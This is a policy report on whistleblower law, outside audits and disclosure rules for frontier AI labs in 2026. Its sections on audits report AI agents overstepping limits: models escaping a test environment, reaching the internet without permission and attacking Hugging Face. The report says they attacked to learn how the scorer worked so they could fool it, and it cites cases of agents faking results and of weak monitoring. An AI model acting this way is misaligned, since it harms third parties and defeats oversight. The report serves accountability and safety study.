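LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however much damage it does. The employee needs only reasonable cause for their belief, but few researchers could say whether an untested danger would kill 40 people or 60.

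SB 53 protects employees' reports to California's attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may leave out members of Congress. The list also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' own incident reports, so an employee who warned that office about a danger that broke no law might have no protection.

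Labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The lab must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2023, when they relied on one executive's screenshots. But with quarterly updates, a lab could still train and release a model before its directors heard the warning.

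An employee needs only good faith to use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the lab punished them. SB 53 does not forbid a lab from trying to identify who made a report, and this may be easy in a small safety team.

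An employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the lab's decision to punish them. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the lab's conduct would scare other employees into silence. If the employee wins, the judge can make the lab pay their legal fees.

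California can fine a lab at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a lab with $500 million in annual revenue, a $10,000 fine is 0.002% of that total. The employee's own lawsuit is a greater risk to the lab.

The shift in the burden of proof matters because employers nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. But SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because the danger a chatbot poses to children is unlikely to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

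A protected warning may also prompt no government action. LawAI argues that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the lab has broken no law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks. Public nuisance law may give the attorney general more power to intervene, since it does not depend on a specific AI rule. His November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on that law, but the court has not yet decided whether the argument works.

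### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who learn through work of breaches of certain EU laws and report them. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), this protection applies to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, from 2 August 2026.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, had opened its reporting channel about eight months earlier. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning the whistleblower's identity (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People with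 no professional link to the company can use a separate complaints tool, but they have to identify themselves.

The directive protects more people than SB 53. It covers contractors, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI. It also protects some people who go to the press. Normally they must report to the authorities first and can go public only if the authorities haven't taken appropriate action within about three months, but they can go public at once if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

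But the directive still covers only reports of breaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a dangerous model will often involve a suspected breach. However, those duties mostly apply to models on the EU market and may not cover models that a lab uses only internally. A researcher in San Francisco would also struggle to enforce European employment rights against a Californian employer.

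### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. LawAI traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.

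A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Workers who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay plus interest, damages and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify, so it is considerably broader than SB 53. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support it but want several changes. They object mainly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. A worker might have to show both that the danger was real and that the lab had handled it badly, while the lab could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial.

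They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Under its current text, a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the same conduct also broke a federal law or posed a serious enough danger. Staff of outside evaluators would have no federal protection against the lab they were testing, because they do not work for it.

Doubling lost pay may not be enough either, because the bill does not mention equity and courts disagree about whether to count shares that an employee has not yet earned. Suppose a researcher is out of work for a year and loses $500,000 in salary and $2 million in shares. If the court counts only the salary, she receives $1 million for a loss of $2.5 million, before any other damages.

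The bill seems to have stalled. In June 2026 it was still with the Senate committee that had received it 13 months earlier, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, which combines whistleblower protections with limits on some state AI laws. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

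### What changes when a lab goes public

Securities law already protects some AI workers, though its purpose is to protect investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Staff at Google and Meta have had this protection for years. Staff at xAI gained it through SpaceX's listing in June 2026, and Anthropic's staff gained it when their company listed in November.

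A publicly traded lab makes formal statements to investors about its risks, and an employee who knows that a statement is seriously misleading can report it as fraud. For example, Anthropic might tell investors that it closely monitors the models it uses internally when its staff know that the monitoring often fails. The employee would need to reasonably believe that the statement deceived shareholders. If the lab had described the danger honestly, there would be no fraud to report, even if the model was very dangerous.

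If a lab is publicly listed, the law may also protect some people outside it. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of a listed company's contractors, as Gitau and colleagues note. An auditor paid by a listed lab might qualify, but one working without a contract or payment might not.

Some securities rules apply even to unlisted companies. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, although OpenAI had no listed shares. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. None of the AI laws or bills described here offers such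 a reward.

### One warning under four sets of rules

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco works for a lab that uses an unreleased model to write much of its code. She comes to believe the model could get past the lab's monitoring and attack outside networks, perhaps including those of hospitals. The lab has published everything it is required to and is following its own safety framework, so it has broken no law. She tells her manager, then a regulator, then an outside auditor and finally a journalist.

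| Whom she tells | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, if passed | Securities law, if the lab is listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected, if the danger is catastrophic | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach | Protected, if she reasonably believes the lab's response is inadequate | Only if she reasonably suspects fraud on investors |
| A regulator | Protected on the same condition, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition |
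| An outside auditor | Not protected | Generally not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Only for a suspected breach, and usually after an official report has failed | Not protected | Not protected |

Under the federal bill, when an employee first raises a concern with her manager, the lab could argue that it has not yet failed to respond, because it may not have had a chance to. Removing the phrase that Gitau and colleagues object to would solve this problem.

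An employee's legal protection mostly stops when she speaks to the lab's auditor, who may be best able to judge whether she is right, but an attorney general's office has few people who can read a model's logs. The lab could close this gap itself by authorising staff to speak to the auditor, or by naming the auditor as an official reporting channel, which the EU's whistleblower directive allows.

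In the US, going to the press is riskier still. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper, because Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports to certain recipients, and the media are not among them.

Speaking to the auditor or the journalist could also weaken the protection she already had. If the lab dismisses her, it can claim it did so because of those conversations and would have kept her if she had told only her manager and the attorney general. Under SB 53 the lab would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but an email to a reporter might be enough to meet that standard.

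She would be in a much stronger position if the lab had broken a promise. Suppose its framework requires a senior committee to approve any internal use of such a model, and the lab skipped that step. She could then report a breach of SB 53 without estimating how many people the model might kill. Colleagues who are not covered employees could report it too. Unfortunately, this also means that a lab that makes vague promises gives its staff fewer violations to report.

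### How often people use these protections

Nobody outside the authorities knows how many AI workers have used these laws. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the warnings he has reviewed from covered employees. The AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. There also seems to be no published survey of how many lab employees know about these channels or would trust them.

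Several of OpenAI's rivals had not published their whistleblowing policies by early 2026. SB 53 requires labs either to tell covered employees about their legal rights every year or to display a notice at work. It does not require labs to publish their internal reporting rules, so outsiders can't easily check who reads a report or whether the lab's lawyers handle it.

Koch writes that OpenAI kept at least one of the 2026 incidents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. No employee is known to have reported it to a regulator before then, though a confidential report might not have become public.

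The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company, according to Gitau and colleagues. Congress closed that gap in 2010, eight years after passing the law. The disputed meaning of "covered employee" could cause similar trouble in California.

### Trade secrets and security

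Labs reasonably worry about broad whistleblower protection. An employee who feels certain they are right may give a model's design, or instructions for bypassing its safeguards, to someone who cannot keep them secure. Competitors would benefit from the design and criminals from the instructions. If the employee is mistaken, the disclosure could do this damage without preventing any danger. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, reports that some safety organisations, including a few that AI companies fund, also worry that too much mandatory transparency would hurt competition.

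This is a good argument against an unlimited right to publish, but a much weaker one against letting more people report to the authorities. Letting contractors report to the attorney general, as employees already may, would send secrets only to an office that can already receive them. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them to another part of government. No government office is perfectly secure, and the federal bill would let a worker go to any of 535 members of Congress, so it would be sensible to add a secure channel like the AI Office's.

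Federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Like most whistleblower laws, this immunity does not cover dangers that are legal. Extending it to serious dangers would let a researcher show the authorities her evidence without fear of a trade secrets lawsuit, while leaking secrets to a competitor would remain illegal.

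For disclosures to the press, the EU's approach seems better than California's, which does not address them at all. The EU gives the authorities time to act first but protects a worker who goes to the press if they ignore the warning. A US version could also require the worker to withhold technical details that would help an attacker. The researcher in the example could then tell a journalist that the lab was running a model it could not reliably monitor, but not how the model got past the monitoring.

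## Outside auditors at OpenAI and Anthropic

An outside auditor searches for problems with the lab's permission, while a whistleblower can report only what she happens to see and may lose her job for it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both let outsiders study internal models and records that the public never sees. But each lab chose its own auditors and could withhold some of their findings from the published reports.

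### What an audit adds to a test

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave the finished model tasks through an online connection, read its raw reasoning and tried a version without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

A test like this can show what one model can do, but little about the rest of the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in training first reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment on 26 May, a month before METR's post. The model mainly responsible for what followed was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it was not the model METR was testing.

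Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, adds that some of the worst risks come from a lab's internal use of a model and depend as much on the lab's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo is paid for this kind of work and would gain from more of it, but the July incident supports its argument.

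Labs had given outsiders access before, but it was usually limited. OpenAI, for example, gave testers early versions of GPT-5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further by examining companies rather than single models. Each participating company gave METR access to its best internal models and told it how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

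*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a standard for this work. It defines an audit as an outsider's rigorous check of a lab's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor may need to see records of past incidents, notes from the meetings where managers approved a release, and accounts of how the lab used its computing power. The auditor also needs to interview staff, who can explain how far daily practice differs from written policy.

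They warn in particular against "portfolio blindness", which means auditing a lab's most visible model and missing a riskier one elsewhere in the company. A lab always has many models, including unfinished versions, research prototypes and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could truthfully report that the public product is well controlled and still give a misleading picture of the company as a whole.

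### Four levels of assurance

Because audits vary so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose grading them by how confident a reader should be in the result. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, through an online connection, and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
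| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, sample logs, incident records and interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
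| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, the auditor largely takes the company's word, so a clean result means only that the auditor found no glaring problems in what the company showed. The fourth level assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. It might suit a treaty between the United States and China, but it was not feasible when the proposal appeared. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.

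They also set conditions for independence. A lead auditor should own no shares in the lab, and an auditing firm should not depend on one client for much of its income. Other industries often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client as a warning sign, though that threshold may be too strict for a field with so few clients. Auditors should disclose conflicts of interest, keep audits separate from consulting, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a lab. Their pay must not depend on the audit's result.

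An auditor may suspect that it will lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from having labs pay their auditors directly, and call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They also propose a government-backed body that could inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation, like the one the US created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

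Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and all three organisations now assess OpenAI. The organisations clearly stand to gain from more auditing, but less from the independence rules, which would also restrict them.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's published timeline and details from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) show that OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening.

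| Date | What people at the two companies knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage the models caused, fixes part of the problem and lets testing resume |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks without OpenAI knowing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
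| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility |

The public therefore knew about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that it was the attacker. The first entry is the most troubling, because someone at OpenAI had seen the warning signs about six weeks before the attack, but OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. An auditor interviewing staff in June might have discovered that failure, which no test of a model would have revealed.

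What OpenAI's overseers knew is less clear. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on new restrictions and their effects, and it later said the committee was overseeing the review. Neither that announcement nor the August account gives the date the committee first heard of the attack or mentions anyone telling it about the signs in May.

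### The investigation by METR and Redwood

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its technical findings. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study why the models had behaved as they did. The three agreed on terms on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood began work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out those terms in detail. The investigators had to answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the test had contributed.

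The original plan allowed two days on site. On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 records of individual model runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in a draft that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 records over six days. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

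METR and Redwood's work corrected OpenAI's public account in at least one respect. OpenAI had first announced that the models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood concluded that the models already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. This matters for preventing a repeat, because guarding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

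The investigators could not run the prototype that led the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

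### Disputes over access

When the reports came out on 26 August, critics asked why OpenAI had given the investigators so little time and such a narrow brief. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, lists their complaints, including the missing prototype and the loss of about a tenth of the activity logs. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Kahn concludes that a regulator should be able to investigate such incidents and compel labs to hand over evidence.

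The complaint about time seems the weaker one. OpenAI tripled the original two days, and the investigators thought the extra visits greatly improved their report. METR described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". METR attributed the gaps in its records partly to resets of the models' test environments, and estimated that it had just over 90% of the relevant activity.

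The narrow brief is a more serious problem, because it left out the questions someone would ask to judge the company rather than the models. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training, what the models did inside OpenAI's network after 13 July, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

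OpenAI dealt with several of these matters in its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the outside investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. The report says that their findings informed its analysis, so readers could easily but wrongly assume that the investigators had endorsed the whole account.

The question about a wider pattern later proved important, because California's attorney general learned of more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and METR had been invited to study only one of them.

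METR had publicly proposed broader investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

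### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI paused work on its models twice after the attack. In August it suspended some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

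The second pause was broader. A research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI stopped both training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It later disclosed this in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI appears to have decided on both pauses itself. METR had no power to order one, and its agreement did not let it assess whether testing was safe to resume. In its August account, OpenAI says only that "we" implemented the first pause and does not name the executive or committee responsible, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Safety and Security Committee insisted on it, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Kahn reports that Anthropic also paused high-risk tests and some reinforcement learning that summer, after its model Claude took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests.

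OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After one of the most severe monitoring alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, a central system could cut off a job's model within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures shorten the delay between an alert and a pause, but OpenAI's employees still decide whether to pause.

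### The promise of "employee-like access"

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. These people are called embedded evaluators, though OpenAI calls them "embedded assessors". In principle, they can follow a model from training to release and ask about anything that looks odd without first negotiating a list of questions.

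Anthropic acted first. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported on 16 October that Anthropic was giving METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews.

OpenAI announced a pilot a month later, after it had dismissed METR's technical contact at the company. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, are taking part. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most extensive arrangement made public. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look for this in training, tests and internal use, and check whether OpenAI could detect it from the models' reasoning. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well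 OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

These investigations are serious, but the assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried researcher therefore cannot approach the assessors quietly, even though they work in the same building.

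OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The pilot probably falls between the first and second levels of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. Apollo's team will see much more than one finished model, but a second-level audit would include interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but he reads it as a retreat. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments to the White House and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

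### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR assessed this claim in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

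These two judgements are compatible because METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

That kind of reassurance weakens as the models improve. On 5 November METR published a second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said the risk report Anthropic had published in August understated this acceleration.

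The reviews' findings are more worrying together than separately. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because of what they cannot yet do, and they are gaining abilities twice as fast, a judgement about July may not hold for long. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. METR published its October review three months after the date it assessed, which is a long time when models are improving that fast.

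Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which applies whether the company has already observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, within a week of METR estimating that much of the acceleration was already happening, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the announcement.

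NPR reported that the review prompted concern outside the company about how close the leading labs are to AI that builds its successors without people, and that some in the field called for new regulation.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic removed from the November review most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own research. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research at one lab would be useful to its competitors. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot check the estimate that matters most and have to trust METR's reading of the data.

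In October, after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not publish the examples, but it could tell readers that the public report gave too favourable an impression. This is a modest benefit of having an outsider read the full version.

Giving auditors broader access does not necessarily let them publish more. Anthropic granted METR broader access than OpenAI gives its assessors, but still kept the most informative evidence out of the November review. To reduce this conflict between access and publication, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted version and sending the full report to the lab's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator. Anthropic's trustees, for example, could read the full report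 without its contents reaching competitors.

### From voluntary audits to compulsory ones

No law required any of these investigations. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

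The accord's main attraction is that it extends outside auditing to companies that have been less open than OpenAI and Anthropic. But the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be in place. Until then, auditors may have little to measure a company against except its own policies. Görgen also pointed out that no public authority has the power to receive the reports.

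The commitments also don't seem to require a deep audit, if OpenAI is right that its pilot satisfies them. A company could meet the deadline with a first-level audit of one finished model, and the public might not be able to tell it from a deeper one unless the auditor disclosed what access it had.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 after pressure from its staff. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

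| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Who is covered | Six companies that agreed to the deadline | Large frontier developers |
| When | Auditors in place by 31 December 2026 | Audits every year from 2028 |
| Can a company withdraw? | Yes, at some cost to its reputation | Not without breaking the law |

METR has to consider whether a harsh report will discourage labs from inviting it back. The Illinois law requires an audit every year, so a lab that dislikes one audit still needs another the next year. But it might look for a more lenient firm, and Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

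The first compulsory audits are more than a year away, which is a weakness because OpenAI's models went from their first unauthorised internet access to an attack on another company in about seven weeks. Congress could also override state AI laws before the audits begin, and some federal proposals would do so in part.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR took no money from OpenAI for the July investigation, as is its usual policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run its analysis. METR therefore comes close to meeting a requirement that Brundage and colleagues impose only at the third level, that the money come from someone other than the lab.

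But an auditor that refuses payment can still lose its access to the labs, and without access it has nothing to report. METR says in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this affected its "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

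Public funding would not solve this as long as the lab can decide whom to admit. The shared pool that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would work better, because no lab could dismiss the supervisors it paid for. Cost should not be an obstacle, since even an audit costing several million dollars a year would be a negligible expense for Anthropic after its stock listing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far chosen their own auditors, mostly well, but they have few to choose from. METR has worked for both labs, and people move easily between auditors and the companies they assess. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues. The rules for OpenAI's pilot include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A government body that accredited auditors and assigned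 them to labs would go further, but it would need more qualified firms than exist today.

The rules on what auditors could publish improved during 2026. In June, OpenAI's communications staff had to approve METR's whole post. In August, the company could still remove any non-public information, but METR was free to describe the terms of its work and say whether the cuts mattered. METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its text noted otherwise. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages. Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its pilot.

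Every audit should at least require a statement of this kind, because it reveals none of the lab's secrets. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without good reason. If that rule had applied in August, METR might have had to report that it could give no assurance about OpenAI's safeguards, instead of listing them among the topics it had agreed not to study.

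### After a bad finding

None of the auditors can make a lab change anything. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, but Anthropic was free to carry on as before. Auditors can, however, give evidence to people with more power. At OpenAI, Transluce may take its concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. At Anthropic, the trustees could use a critical review to press the directors they elect, or to replace them.

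An audit contract could make this less dependent on goodwill. If an auditor found that a lab's monitoring missed a tenth of the runs it was supposed to cover, for example, the contract could give the lab 30 days to fix the gap or explain in writing why it would not. If the auditor were not satisfied, it would send the full finding to the committee or board with authority over releases, which would have to record its decision before the next model came out. If the danger were immediate, such as a model that had escaped its test environment, the auditor would contact that body the same day.

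## Disclosure laws and the regulators that enforce them

California's attorney general can punish a lab for breaking its own safety framework, which no auditor can do. This power comes from SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach with stronger penalties. All three laws require the largest labs to write down how they manage the worst dangers, follow what they wrote and report serious incidents.

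*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they regulate early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack by letting labs design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the results and giving officials some means of checking.

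| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year for most duties | Same | None |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
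| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Can restrict or recall a model within the EU, but does not approve it beforehand |

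### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large lab's framework to explain how the lab decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The lab must also publish a report with each new model summarising its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

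The lab chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. If it makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop an inconvenient promise up to 30 days before explaining why. It can also leave a promise out of the framework, as OpenAI did with its promise to stop developing a "Critical" model, and the state then cannot fine it under SB 53 for breaking that promise.

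The fine depends on how severe the violation is and is capped at $1 million. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the clause on fines mentions only large developers.

SB 53 gives officials little chance to object before a release. A lab can publish its report on a model when it releases the model, and nobody in government has to read the report first.

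### New York

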